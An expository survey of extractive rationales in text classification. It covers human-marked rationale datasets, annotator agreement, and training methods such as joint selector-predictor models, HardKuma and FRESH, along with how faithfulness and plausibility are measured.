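# Extractive rationales: training models on human-marked evidence and testing whether the selected text drives the prediction

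## What a rationale is, and the datasets in which people marked them

Text classification is the task of assigning a label to a passage. For example, a program that sorts film reviews should label the sentence "The sequel looks lovely, but the story is dull and I left before the end" as *negative*. A person who had to justify that label would probably mark only "the story is dull" and "I left before the end". Those marks are a human rationale, the part of an input that annotators (people who label data for machine learning) marked as supporting the correct label. An extractive rationale, or rationale for short, consists of words, spans or sentences of the input that a model presents as the basis of its prediction.

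Researchers want rationales because neural networks output a label and a probability but nothing that a reader could check. *Teach Me to Explain* (Wiegreffe and Marasović, 2021), a review of 65 datasets that contain explanations, lists debugging and measuring bias among the reasons for wanting a justification of each prediction. Unlike a rationale, a free-text explanation is newly written and may include facts that the input lacks. Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola, who introduced the term "extractive rationale" in 2016, required a rationale to be short, coherent and sufficient for the prediction without the rest of the text. Later work also required it to contain all the evidence for the prediction.

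Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, prefer "highlight" to "rationale", because "rationale" suggests that the model selected the words with a human-like intention, which it may not have. "Rationale" remains the more common term for historical reasons, but they raise a real difficulty.

### Plausibility and faithfulness

Plausibility is how convincing a rationale is to people. Faithfulness is how accurately a rationale reflects what the model relied on for its prediction. A rationale can have either property without the other, as the review of the sequel shows.

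Suppose a classifier learned from a collection in which nearly every review of a sequel was negative, and its output for this review depends on the word "sequel". Replacing that word with "film" changes the output to *positive*, while deleting the complaint about the story changes nothing. If the system displays "the story is dull" as its rationale, the rationale is plausible but unfaithful. Readers will accept it and trust a classifier that is going to mislabel the next enthusiastic review of a sequel. If the system displays "sequel", the rationale is faithful but implausible. Nobody would accept that word as a reason to think the reviewer disliked the film, but it is more useful to a developer because it exposes the defect. If the classifier's output did depend on "dull", displaying that word would give a rationale that is both plausible and faithful.

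Plausibility is comparatively easy to assess, because one can ask people or compare the displayed words with those that people marked. Faithfulness concerns what happens inside the model, and *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) describes how best to measure it as an open question. The field does have a convention for select-then-predict models, in which one component (the selector) chooses part of the text and another (the predictor) outputs the label from that part alone. According to Jacovi and Goldberg, the literature accepts a rationale from such a model as faithful if the chosen text was provably the predictor's only input. They consider this standard too weak because of what the selector may do before it passes the text on.

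### From movie reviews to a common benchmark

Annotators marked rationales before anyone used them to explain a neural network. Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko (2007), in *Using “Annotator Rationales” to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization*, wanted to train a classifier on fewer examples. A label identifies a review as negative but not which of its several hundred words made it so, and a learning algorithm normally needs many reviews to learn this. A person who has just read the review can mark those words with little extra effort.

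They started from 2,000 film reviews, half positive and half negative, which Pang and Lee had collected from the Internet Movie Database. One of the three researchers marked 1,800 of them, highlighting on average 8.55 passages per review, and the last 200 served as the test set. From each marked review the researchers then made several "contrast" reviews by deleting one highlighted passage at a time. Their classifier, a support vector machine, represents a review as a vector *x* that records which of 17,744 words and punctuation marks occur in it, and it learns a weight vector *w*. Training normally asks that *w · x* be large and positive for positive reviews and large and negative for negative ones. The new method adds, for each contrast review *v*, the constraint

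*y* (*w · x* − *w · v*) ≥ *μ* (1 − *ξ*),

where *y* is +1 or −1 according to the label, *μ* is the margin that the researchers want between the two versions, and *ξ* allows a violation of the constraint at a cost. In words, the classifier should be more confident about the complete review than about the same review without a passage that a person thought important.

With 1,600 training reviews, using the marks raised accuracy from 88.5% to 92.2%, removing about a third of the errors. Marking half of the reviews gave 91.7%, nearly the whole gain. Zaidan and colleagues also trained ordinary classifiers on parts of the text. Deleting the marked passages from the training reviews lowered accuracy, but training on the marked passages alone lowered it more. The marked passages held much of the evidence, and the unmarked text also contained patterns that helped the classifier.

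In a follow-up paper, *Modeling Annotators*, Zaidan and Eisner (2008) explained why they had people mark stretches of text rather than the features that the classifier computes. Annotators can mark text without knowing anything about the classifier, and other researchers can reuse the marks with a different classifier. *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training* (2025), for example, still uses these reviews as a test bed, along with 750 invasion biology abstracts with marked evidence.

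By the end of the 2010s there were many such collections, each with its own format and measures. DeYoung and colleagues converted seven of them to one format and called the result ERASER (Evaluating Rationales And Simple English Reasoning). Each instance has an input, a label and a human rationale. The sizes below are rounded totals across the training, validation and test portions, and a token is roughly a word or a punctuation mark.

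| Dataset | Task | Instances | Average length in tokens | How much of the evidence annotators marked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence Inference | Report whether a clinical trial found that a treatment raised, lowered or did not change an outcome | 9,900 | 4,761 | Enough; all of it in part of the validation and test sets |
| BoolQ | Answer a yes/no question from a Wikipedia article | 10,700 | 3,583 | Enough; all of it in 199 test documents |
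| Movie Reviews | Label a review positive or negative | 2,000 | 774 | Enough; all of it in the test set |
| FEVER | Label a claim as supported or refuted by a source | 110,000 | 327 | All, "more or less" |
| MultiRC | Judge whether a candidate answer to a question is true | 32,000 | 303 | All, "more or less" |
| CoS-E | Choose one of five answers to a common-sense question | 10,900 | 28 | All, "more or less" |
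| e-SNLI | Name the logical relation between two sentences | 569,000 | 16 (per sentence) | All, "more or less" |

The last column matters because when annotators mark only enough evidence to justify the label, a model that finds the rest will look wrong compared with them. Exhaustive marks can cover much more text. In the validation portion of the movie reviews, the original marks cover 7.45% of the text, whereas the exhaustive marks that DeYoung and colleagues collected for 50 further reviews cover 19.1%. For the clinical trials, the figures are 1.38% and 4.47%.

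Researchers also disagree on which datasets belong in which row. Wiegreffe and Marasović point out that Carton and colleagues expect the FEVER marks to be incomplete, while ERASER classes them as complete. They class e-SNLI as incomplete because its guidelines counted an explanation of a contradiction as correct if it named one piece of evidence. They conclude that one cannot reliably infer completeness from a general description of how a dataset was made.

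### What the annotators were told

The relaxed guidelines for the 2007 reviews told annotators to highlight the words and phrases that would tell someone to see the film, or not to see it, but also said "You do not need to go out of your way to mark everything." Annotators could skim a plot summary, even if that meant missing a passage. The researcher who marked the 1,800 reviews already knew each review's label and looked for text that supported it.

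Many later annotators also knew the correct label when they marked the text. The workers who built CoS-E saw the answer and explained why it was the most appropriate one. For *e-SNLI*, Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2018) showed workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's crowdsourcing site, a pair of sentences with its label. The task, natural language inference, is to decide whether the second sentence (the hypothesis) follows from the first (the premise), conflicts with it or does neither. These relations are labelled entailment, contradiction and neutral. For example, "A man in an orange vest leans over a pickup truck" entails "A man is touching a truck". Workers highlighted the words they considered essential to the relation and then wrote a one-sentence explanation that used them.

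The interface enforced rules about where the highlights could go, and the rules depended on the label:

- For entailment, workers had to mark at least one word in the premise. Camburu's thesis, *Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (2020), adds that they could mark words in the hypothesis as well and that she encouraged this.
- For contradiction, they had to mark at least one word in each sentence.
- For neutral pairs, they had to mark at least one word in the hypothesis and could not mark the premise.

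Camburu and colleagues did this to stress that the relation runs in one direction, to stop workers from confusing the two sentences, and to filter out careless submissions. As a side effect, one can infer a good deal about the label from the position of the marks alone, which matters for any model that learns to reproduce the marks.

The neutral pairs raise a more basic problem. A pair is neutral because the premise neither entails nor contradicts the hypothesis, and no word in the hypothesis shows that by itself. Wiegreffe and Marasović see the same problem with the harmless comments in WikiAttack, a dataset of personal attacks. The label "no attack" is justified by the absence of abuse, which annotators can't highlight. Some labels therefore have no good extractive rationale, and Wiegreffe and Marasović recommend that researchers check for this before they collect marks or score models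 against them.

They also doubt the practice of asking one person to justify a label that another person or a system chose. An annotator who disagrees with the label, or is unsure about it, can only guess at someone else's reasons. Results in *ER-Test* (2022) are consistent with this concern. Annotators who only marked explanations reached a rationale overlap of 0.78, compared with 0.66 for those who also chose the label. Some of the agreement in datasets where annotators were given the label may therefore come from the label itself.

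Some "human rationales" were originally marked for purposes other than explaining a label. In MultiRC, people marked sentences to check that each question required several of them. *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (2025) uses two standard datasets in which linguistic annotators had identified names and types of phrase. It changes the task to predicting whether a sentence contains a name or a particular type of phrase, and uses the original marks as the rationale.

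### How far annotators agree

The usual statistic is Cohen's kappa, which corrects the observed agreement *p*ₒ for the agreement *p*ₑ expected by chance: κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ). The correction matters because annotators leave most words unmarked. If two people each mark a tenth of the words at random, they will agree on 82% of words on average, so an observed agreement of 90% gives a kappa of only about 0.44.

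DeYoung and colleagues report kappas of 0.62 for BoolQ and CoS-E, 0.71 for the movie reviews, 0.73 for MultiRC, 0.74 for e-SNLI and 0.85 for FEVER, and describe all of these as substantial or better. The FEVER figure comes from only 24 documents. The CoS-E figure comes from 100 and has a standard deviation of 0.31, so agreement varied a great deal from question to question. Only e-SNLI has a large sample, 9,807 pairs with three annotators each. For e-SNLI, BoolQ and the movie reviews, each annotator is compared with a majority vote that includes their own, which raises the kappa. Evidence Inference has no kappa because only one medical professional marked each document.

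In the 2007 study, four annotators worked on a common set of reviews, and their averages ranged from 5 to 11 marked passages per review. For the annotator who marked the fewest, 91% of passages overlapped with one that someone else had marked. For the annotator who marked the most, only 40% overlapped with the passages of the annotator who marked the fewest. So people mostly found the same strong passages but differed in how many weaker ones they marked. In one case, an annotator marked "Even with its numerous flaws, the movie all comes together" as evidence that the review was positive, and another marked part of the same passage as evidence that it was negative.

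Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Re-Examining Human Annotations for Interpretable NLP*, tested how much the annotation procedure shapes the marks. They first noted that ERASER and its sources described the workers but omitted the detailed instructions for the three datasets that DeYoung and colleagues re-annotated, while for the other four they gave detailed instructions but did not describe the workers. Chiang and Lee then took 100 common-sense questions from CoS-E and 100 sentences from SST-2, a set of short film-review sentences, and had Mechanical Turk workers mark the words that supported the known answer.

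The quality of the marks depended first on the choice of workers. When workers needed approval from previous clients on more than 80% of their work, about 17% of the submissions for CoS-E contained no marks, although the instructions warned that such submissions would be rejected. Raising the threshold to 95% cut the share to about 1.7%, but some submissions were still obviously bad, with marks on only the opening words or on words like "the". Amazon's "Master" qualification did not solve the problem, so the two researchers picked reliable workers by hand.

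Chiang and Lee varied the instructions they gave those workers. People marked 21% of an SST-2 sentence when asked to mark a word if removing it would lower their confidence in the sentiment, and 45% when the examples showed whole phrases. The removal instruction also produced the best agreement among annotators, and marks collected under different instructions mostly agreed poorly with each other. Chiang and Lee then used the marks to score five attribution methods, which rate how important each input word is to a trained model. Integrated Gradients agreed with the marks more than plain gradients did under the removal instruction (0.47 against 0.42), but less when the examples showed whole phrases (0.34 against 0.41). A hundred sentences are too few to settle which method is better, but the results show that a ranking by plausibility can depend on one sentence in the annotators' instructions.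 Most of the SST-2 pattern did not recur on CoS-E, where questions are shorter and people agreed more.

### Datasets from 2025 and 2026

New datasets with human-marked rationales have come largely from research on hate speech, where a moderator may have to justify a decision. *Disagreeing Rationales* (2026) uses two of them, HateXplain and HateBRXplain, and notes how few datasets mark individual words for subjective tasks. HateXplain, from 2021, has 20,000 posts with three annotators each. HateBRXplain, from 2025, has 7,000 Portuguese comments on Brazilian politicians, marked by two experts. Agreement on the rationales, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (a relative of kappa), is 0.49 for HateXplain and 0.62 for HateBRXplain. *X-MuTeST* (January 2026) added a multilingual hate-speech dataset in which three annotators mark every post word by word. After unsatisfactory first rounds, the annotators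 received further guidance and marked the data again, and agreement rose. It is hard to tell from kappa whether they had come to see the evidence more clearly or had learned a convention in the guidance sessions.

When annotators mark different words, researchers have to decide which words count as the human rationale. *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* builds two versions of HateXplain, one whose rationales include every word that any annotator marked and one whose rationales include only the words that all of them marked. *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (2025) keeps a word if at least half of the annotators who gave a rationale marked it.

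In some newer datasets, language models mark the rationales. *Extractive Fact Decomposition for Interpretable Natural Language Inference in one Forward Pass* (2025) introduces SYRP, a corpus of about a million sentence pairs from eight inference datasets. A language model received each pair with its correct label and picked out the relevant spans. On a manually marked sample, its spans had a 69% overlap with the human ones, measured as the words in both selections divided by the words in either. *Learning to Explain* (2026) has a language model write rationales for SST-2 and for CoLA, a set of sentences that people judged grammatical or not, and has two people verify 195 and 51 of them. The alphas, 0.84 and 0.64, look high next to those for hate speech, but approving a proposed rationale is easier than producing one. People also contribute less to the "human rationales" in these corpora than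 they did in 2007.

### Three uses of the marks

Researchers use human rationales for purposes that place quite different demands on them. Wiegreffe and Marasović separate three.

Used as an extra training signal, the marks help a classifier predict labels better, even if the model never outputs a rationale. Zaidan and colleagues used them this way in 2007, and the method tolerates incomplete marks. When they discarded a random part of the marks in every review, to imitate a lazy annotator, the results were about the same as with complete marks on only some of the reviews.

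Human marks can be used to train a model to produce its own rationales. In this technique, called rationale supervision, training penalises the model when it selects different words from those people marked. The model therefore also learns the quirks of the annotation. If the marks are incomplete, it learns to pass over evidence, and if annotators followed rules like those for e-SNLI, it learns where to select words for each label.

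Researchers use the marks to score the plausibility of rationales that a model has already produced. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes agreement with human highlights as the common proxy for plausibility. It is a rough proxy because a dataset with one set of marks per text penalises a model for finding another set that people would accept just as readily. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) asks evaluators to allow for several valid explanations and to consider the expertise of the people judging them. When a study uses the same kind of marks both to steer the model's attention (the weights it places on input words) and to score the result, as *Aligning Attention* does, high agreement shows mainly that the model learned to imitate the marks.

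Agreement with human rationales is also a limited test because they support, by definition, the correct label, and models are sometimes wrong. If a classifier labels the review of the sequel *positive* because of the words "looks lovely", then those words are its faithful rationale, but they score zero against the words that annotators marked for *negative*. Agreement is therefore least informative about wrong predictions, which developers would most want explained.

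## How models are trained to select their own rationales

In a select-then-predict model, the predictor receives only the rationale. Other models read the complete text and output a rationale beside the label, so words outside the rationale could also have influenced the prediction. The fifteen-word review of the sequel, "The sequel looks lovely, but the story is dull and I left before the end", can serve as the input for every design. Its label is *negative*.

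### Joint training

In *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016) trained a selector (their "generator") and a predictor (their "encoder") together on texts and labels, without human rationales. One training step on the review goes as follows.

1. The selector reads all fifteen words, from left to right and from right to left, and computes a probability of selecting each one, perhaps 0.8 for "dull" and 0.1 for "looks".
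2. For each word, the program draws a 1 or a 0 at random according to that probability. The resulting row of ones and zeros is the mask, *z*. Suppose that the draw gives 1 for "the story is dull" and 0 for the other eleven words.
3. The predictor receives "the story is dull" and outputs a label.
4. The program compares this output with the correct label and adjusts both networks.

In the simpler version of the model, each draw is independent of the others. In a second version, each draw also depends on the earlier ones, which makes it easier to select whole phrases. The second version learned faster, but the two reached similar results.

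Without a further constraint, the selector could pass on the entire text. The training cost therefore has three terms:

cost(*z*, *x*, *y*) = ‖pred(*z*, *x*) − *y*‖² + λ₁ Σ *z*ₜ + λ₂ Σ |*z*ₜ − *z*ₜ₋₁|

The first term of the loss is the squared difference between the predictor's output and the correct label *y*. The labels were ratings rescaled to between 0 and 1; classifiers use the usual classification loss instead. The second term counts the selected words. The third counts the places where the mask switches between 0 and 1, so it penalises fragments. When Lei and colleagues evaluated rationales, they set λ₂, the weight on the third term, to twice λ₁, the weight on the second. The penalty for selecting "the story is dull" is then 8λ₁, half for the four words and half for the two switches. The penalty for selecting the four separate words "story", "dull", "left" and "end" is 18λ₁, because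 the mask switches seven times.

The stated aim was a rationale that leads to nearly the same prediction as the full text, but the loss compares the prediction with the correct label, and training involves no full-text model. The rationale therefore applies only to the predictor that received it and cannot explain what another classifier would have done with the whole review.

Where a dataset has human rationales, researchers can add a fourth term for rationale supervision. DeYoung and colleagues did so for their benchmark, using the cross-entropy

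−Σ [*m*ₜ log *p*ₜ + (1 − *m*ₜ) log(1 − *p*ₜ)],

where *m*ₜ is 1 if annotators marked word *t* and 0 if they did not, and *p*ₜ is the selector's probability for that word. If people marked "dull", a probability of 0.8 adds 0.22 to the cost and a probability of 0.1 adds 2.30.

Lei and colleagues tested their model on 1.5 million reviews from the website BeerAdvocate, where users rate a beer's appearance, smell, palate and taste separately. The ratings have an average correlation of 63.5% between aspects, so a selector trained on appearance ratings could pick words about smell and still support good predictions. To reduce this problem, the researchers trained on subsets of 80,000 to 90,000 reviews in which the ratings were less correlated. People had labeled each sentence in about 1,000 other reviews by the aspect it describes. When the model predicted appearance, 96.3% of the words it selected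 came from sentences about appearance. The figures were 95.1% for smell and 80.2% for palate. Selecting the most heavily weighted words of an attention model gave 80.6%, 88.4% and 65.3%, respectively. These are strong results for a model trained without marked sentences, though they are partly due to the researchers' choice of reviews.

### Training through a yes-or-no choice

Neural networks learn by gradient descent, which computes how the loss would change if each parameter changed slightly, then moves every parameter in the direction that lowers the loss. This works for the predictor but fails for the selector, because the selector chooses words by random draw. If the probability of selecting "lovely" rises from 0.10 to 0.11, the draw will usually come out the same, the predictor will receive the same words, and the loss will not change, so there is no gradient for training the selector.

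The *average* cost over all possible masks does have a slope, since it changes smoothly with the probabilities. It is also far too expensive to compute. Fifteen words have 32,768 possible masks, and a beer review of average length, about 145 words, has roughly 4 × 10⁴³. Lei and colleagues estimated the slope from a few random draws, using a method from reinforcement learning called REINFORCE. It rests on the identity

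∂E[cost] / ∂θ = E[cost · ∂ log *p*(*z*|*x*) / ∂θ],

where E is the average over masks, θ stands for the selector's parameters, and *p*(*z*|*x*) is the probability of drawing mask *z* for text *x*. The program draws several masks, computes the cost of each and lowers each mask's probability in proportion to its cost, so that cheap masks gain on expensive ones. The estimate is correct on average but noisy, because a single number scales the update for all fifteen words. If a draw contains both "the" and "dull" and the prediction turns out well, the update favours "the" along with "dull", and only many more draws can separate the two.

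Bastings, Aziz and Titov (2019), in *Interpretable Neural Predictions with Differentiable Binary Variables*, replaced the draw of a 0 or 1 with a draw from a distribution they call HardKuma. It produces exactly 0 or exactly 1 a good part of the time and a fraction otherwise. For each word the selector computes two positive numbers, *a* and *b*. The program then draws *u* evenly between 0 and 1 and turns it into the mask value *h*:

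*k* = (1 − (1 − *u*)^(1/*b*))^(1/*a*)

*t* = *l* + (*r* − *l*) *k*

*h* = min(1, max(0, *t*))

The constants *l* and *r* lie slightly outside the range from 0 to 1, at −0.1 and 1.1 in the paper's example. With *a* = *b* = 0.5, a draw of *u* = 0.05 gives *h* = 0, *u* = 0.5 gives *h* = 0.575, and *u* = 0.9 gives *h* = 1. About 16% of draws give exactly 0 and about 21% give exactly 1. The predictor receives each word's vector multiplied by *h*.

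All the randomness now lies in *u*, which does not depend on the selector. For a given *u*, a small change in *a* or *b* changes *h* smoothly (except where *h* is cut off at 0 or 1), so the program can compute how the selection of each word affects the loss. There is also an exact formula for the expected number of selected words. Bastings and colleagues used it to set a target share of the text, and training raised or lowered the length penalty until the model met the target. When they tried the same with the REINFORCE version, training became unstable and the model sometimes selected every word.

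On five-class sentiment classification of SST's film-review sentences, their model reached 45.8% accuracy while using about 40% of the text. The REINFORCE version reached 42.2%, and a model that read all the text reached 47.4%. But their model's rationales are less clear-cut, because at test time it gives each word the most likely mask value, which can be 0, 1 or anything in between. A word with a mask value of 0.3 still reaches the predictor in weakened form, so a highlighted word may have counted fully or hardly at all.

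*Deriving Machine Attention from Human Rationales* (2018) used the model of Lei and colleagues to generate rationales automatically, because collecting them from people is expensive. To make training faster and more stable, it sampled the mask with the "Gumbel trick", a smooth approximation of the yes-or-no draw.

With either kind of mask, joint training guarantees that a word with a mask value of 0 never reaches the predictor, but only if the predictor processes the selected words from scratch. In a modern language network, the vector for "dull" already contains information about the words around it, so a predictor that reused the selector's vectors could receive information about "sequel" without receiving the word. DeYoung and colleagues call select-then-predict models inherently faithful on the condition that the two networks are independent. Because they consider this structure enough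 to establish faithfulness, they score such models only on labels and on agreement with human marks. The guarantee also does not cover the selector, which reads all fifteen words and may select "the story is dull" because of "sequel".

### Pipelines trained on human rationales

Training the two components separately avoids the problem of the yes-or-no choice, if people have marked rationales for the selector to imitate. DeYoung and colleagues describe a pipeline of this kind that Lehman and colleagues built in 2019 for clinical trial reports. It works on whole sentences, so suppose the reviewer had written three: "The sequel looks lovely. The story is dull. I left before the end."

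The selector reads one sentence at a time and classifies it as a rationale or not. It learns from sentences that people marked and randomly chosen unmarked sentences. A second network with the same architecture but its own parameters learns to predict the label from rationale sentences. In a variant called BERT-to-BERT, DeYoung and colleagues replaced both networks with BERT, a language model pre-trained on large amounts of text and then adapted to a task.

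In teacher forcing, the predictor is trained on the sentences that people marked, but at test time it receives the sentences that the selector picked. This makes training simple and leaves the predictor unprepared for the selector's mistakes. People mark sentences that support the correct label, so praise in the predictor's training data nearly always comes with a positive label. If the selector wrongly picks "The sequel looks lovely" from a negative review, the predictor will almost certainly output *positive*.

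The benchmark results are consistent with such a weakness but don't prove it. On the four datasets where both designs used BERT, the jointly trained model with rationale supervision predicted labels better than BERT-to-BERT: 0.914 against 0.860 on the movie reviews, 0.655 against 0.633 on MultiRC, 0.477 against 0.344 on CoS-E and 0.917 against 0.733 on e-SNLI. The CoS-E figures are accuracies, and the others are macro F1 scores, which average a combined measure of precision and recall over the classes. DeYoung and colleagues suggest that the joint model gained from being able to select any words, while the pipeline had to take sentences. This can't fully explain the gains, because the pipeline also selected individual words on CoS-E and e-SNLI. On the other three datasets the pipeline won by a wide margin, for example 0.877 against 0.719 on FEVER, but there the joint model used older word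 vectors instead of BERT, so the comparison is not fair.

A pipeline, like joint training, guarantees that unselected sentences never reach the predictor. But the pipeline's selector gets no signal from the predictor and learns only which sentences people tend to mark.

Some researchers have dispensed with the separate selector. Glockner, Habernal and Gurevych (2020), in *Why do you think that?*, gave each sentence of a document to one BERT model, which predicts a label from that sentence alone. The highest of its output scores for sentence *i* serves as a confidence *c*ᵢ. Training minimises a weighted sum of the losses ℓᵢ for the individual sentences:

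Σ *w*ᵢ ℓᵢ, with *w*ᵢ = exp(*c*ᵢ / τ) / Σⱼ exp(*c*ⱼ / τ)

The model lowers this sum most easily by being confident about sentences from which it can predict the correct label and unconfident about the rest. The weights are forced to add up to 1 because otherwise the model could shrink the loss without limit by giving every sentence a large negative score. The constant τ controls how quickly training settles on a single sentence. At test time, the model uses the sentence it is most confident about as the rationale and the label it predicts from that sentence as its final prediction.

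Without any human marks, this model scored 90.1 in macro F1 (on a scale of 0 to 100) on FEVER, compared with 90.2 for BERT with the full text and 87.7 for the BERT-to-BERT pipeline. On movie reviews it scored 53.3, compared with 90.1 for full-text BERT. Glockner and colleagues attribute part of this gap to the small training set and the long documents, but most of it to reviews containing evidence for both labels. In a negative review, a sentence such as "The sequel looks lovely" is strong evidence for the wrong label. Picking the most confident sentence works when a single sentence determines the label, but fails when the label depends on weighing one passage against another.

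### Taking the rationale from another model's scores

*Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction* (Jain, Wiegreffe and colleagues, 2020) introduces FRESH (Faithful Rationale Extraction from Saliency tHresholding), a three-component method designed to allow separate training without human rationales.

One method starts by training an ordinary BERT classifier on the full texts. This classifier is used only to score how important each word is, based on either gradients (how strongly the output reacts to small changes in the word's vector) or attention weights. The attention version takes the weights from the special token at the start of BERT's input to each word, averages them over the attention heads of the second-to-last layer, and adds them up where BERT has split a word into pieces.

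Jain and colleagues then turn the scores into a rationale of fixed length. Suppose the scores for the review are 0.30 for "dull", 0.15 for "lovely", 0.12 for "left", 0.10 for "sequel", 0.08 for "story" and 0.025 for each of the ten other words, and that the rationale may contain a fifth of the text, or three words. The "top-*k*" rule selects the three highest-scoring words, "lovely", "dull" and "left". The "contiguous" rule selects the three adjacent words with the highest total, "story is dull". Jain and colleagues also trained a tagger, a model that marks individual words, to reproduce these selections. The tagger did not improve the results, but it can also learn from human marks.

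Finally, a new BERT model trains only on the extracted words and their labels. Unlike the predictor in a pipeline, it trains on the same kind of text it will receive later, including the first classifier's odd choices. Every step is ordinary supervised training, so the method doesn't need REINFORCE or penalty weights that must be tuned.

The importance scores need not be faithful to the first classifier. Researchers dispute whether attention weights explain a model's predictions, but the weights can still be used to choose words because the claim of faithfulness covers only the final predictor. If the first classifier relied on "sequel" but its attention fell on "dull", the final predictor would receive "dull". The displayed rationale would then show what the final predictor read, but not what the first classifier relied on. To get the guarantee when auditing a classifier already in use,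 an auditor would have to replace it with the FRESH predictor.

Jain and colleagues acknowledge two limits to the guarantee. They can identify which part of a document informed a classification, but they cannot readily say why the method selected it and do not clearly understand how the predictor uses it. Both limits apply to joint training and to pipelines. For example, if the predictor received only "The story is dull", a reader would still not know whether the label depended on "dull", "story" or the number of words.

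### What selection costs in accuracy

A predictor that receives a fraction of the text should do worse than one that reads all of it. Jain and colleagues measured the difference on five datasets, including AGNews, a collection of news articles sorted by topic. They rebuilt the two jointly trained models with BERT and let each method use the same share of the text. The table gives the mean macro F1 over several training runs, using the better of the two selection rules for each joint model and the best of four variants for FRESH.

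| Dataset | Share of text kept | Full text | FRESH | Lei and colleagues | Bastings and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST (two classes) | 20% | .90 | .81 | .74 | .60 |
| AGNews | 20% | .94 | .91 | .92 | .77 |
| Evidence Inference | 10% | .73 | .68 | .53 | .50 |
| Movie Reviews | 30% | .95 | .94 | .87 | not reported |
| MultiRC | 20% | .68 | .67 | .64 | .44 |

FRESH scores one to nine points lower than the full-text model, and the drop is largest where little text remains. A fifth of an average SST sentence is about three words, while 30% of a movie review is more than 200 words. The one-point drop on MultiRC is less impressive than it looks because the full-text model was not very good at that task.

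FRESH beats the joint models on every dataset except AGNews, but the table somewhat overstates its advantage because its best variant differs by dataset. Attention scores do better on SST, and gradient scores do better on MultiRC. On SST, the gradient variants reached only .70 and .68, below the joint model of Lei and colleagues. A developer would have to choose a variant in advance, using held-out data.

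The main problem with the joint models was unreliable training. Scores varied widely between runs that differed only in their random starting point. On SST, the top-*k* version of Lei and colleagues' model averaged .74, but its runs ranged from .47 to .84, and the best run beat every run of FRESH. On AGNews, Bastings and colleagues' model ranged from .18 to .78 under the contiguous rule. The results also depended heavily on the two penalty weights, λ₁ and λ₂, and Jain and colleagues had to search for good values again whenever they changed the rationale length.

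Both joint models also tended to collapse, selecting either the complete text or none of it. The cost function helps explain this, because a mask of all ones or all zeros never switches and so avoids the penalty on fragments. If the length penalty is too weak, selecting everything is the safest way to predict well. If it is too strong, selecting nothing adds little loss beyond that of a poor prediction, and the predictor can still guess the most common label. The models collapsed even though Jain and colleagues had already softened the length penalty to λ₁ · max(0, |*z*|/*L* − *d*), where |*z*| is the number of selected words, *L* the length of the text and *d* an allowance. With an allowance of 20%, selecting three words of the review incurs no penalty, and selecting a fourth adds a penalty of 0.07λ₁.

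To compare the methods, Jain and colleagues cut the joint models' rationales to the permitted length at test time. A predictor that had received complete texts in training was then given fragments, so the cut itself may explain some of the gap in the table. Selection reduced accuracy far less in Bastings and colleagues' experiments with their own, smaller networks. On SNLI, the collection of sentence pairs underlying e-SNLI, they used their mask values in place of a model's attention weights between the two sentences. Accuracy was 85.5%, against 86.5% with ordinary attention, although more than 90% of the weights were exactly zero.

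Label scores do not always reveal that a model's rationale selection has collapsed. When DeYoung and colleagues trained the model of Lei and colleagues on MultiRC without human rationales, its selection degenerated and had zero overlap with the human marks. Yet its macro F1 for labels was 0.648, against 0.655 for the version trained with human rationales. The same happened on CoS-E, where label accuracy was 0.476 without human rationales and 0.477 with them.

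Selecting part of a text sometimes gives better results than using all of it. Lei and colleagues also applied their model to AskUbuntu, a forum where users often include a lot of irrelevant detail in their technical questions, and had it find earlier questions on the same problem. Using about 12% of the words, the model reached a mean average precision (a measure of how high the right questions rank) of 54.6%, against 53.0% with the full body of the question. Using the titles, which users had written as summaries, gave a higher score of 60.0%.

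### Models that read everything

The remaining designs avoid the cost of selection because the predictor keeps the whole text. Researchers add a second objective to an ordinary classifier:

*L* = *L*_task(*y*, *ŷ*) + *L*_rationale(*m*, *r̂*)

The first term is the usual loss between the correct label *y* and the predicted label *ŷ*. The second is the cross-entropy between the human marks *m* and the model's score *r̂* for each word. In the tagging version, the network has an extra output that labels each word as part of the rationale or not. In the attention version, *r̂* is the attention weights, and training shifts them towards the marked words. *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* uses the attention version and, for a separate purpose, trains taggers that have no classification task. Neither version involves random sampling, so ordinary gradient descent is enough.

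For the review, the tagger would learn to mark "the story is dull" and "I left before the end", because people mark phrases like these. Meanwhile, the part that predicts the label receives all fifteen words and may rely on "sequel". Both terms of the loss would still be low, because neither requires the label prediction to depend on the tagged words. A tagged rationale is thus a prediction of what annotators would have marked, and the model may not have used it to predict the label.

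Steering the attention links the rationale more closely to the prediction, since the classifier uses the attention weights to compute its output. The link is still loose because, as Jain and colleagues point out, the vector at each position of such a network may contain information from any other position. A high weight on "dull" can therefore pass on information about "sequel". Results on whether the marks make such classifiers more accurate vary from task to task.

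Most recent studies that train on human rationales use these full-input designs. *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* reports that work in this area from 2022 to 2025 has largely steered the attention of BERT-like models, with some studies training a tagger and a classifier together. Its own four models have between 110 and 160 million parameters, which is very small by current standards. *Aligning Attention*, also from 2025, steers attention in the same way for hate speech. Because the survey in *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* covers training on human rationales, it leaves out select-then-predict models trained on labels alone. Work on end-to-end training has also continued, as in *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions* (2025). Language models that write out their evidence have become another source of rationales, as in *Learning to Explain* (2026).

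Brinner and Zarrieß (2025), in *Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization*, question whether extracting rationales requires special training at all. Their method, MaRC, starts from a finished classifier and searches for a mask for one text at a time. Each word has a mask value λ between 0 and 1, and the method blends the word's vector with that of a padding token, a filler that the classifier has learned to ignore. For the review and the label *negative*, gradient descent adjusts the mask values to minimise

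−*S*(*x̃*) + *S*(*x̃*ᶜ) + Ω_λ + Ω_σ,

where *S* is the classifier's score for *negative*, *x̃* is the review with the unselected words faded out, and *x̃*ᶜ is the reverse, the review with the selected words faded out. The two Ω terms favour short selections and similar values for neighbouring words. The method thus looks for a compact passage that is enough for the label and whose removal takes the label away.

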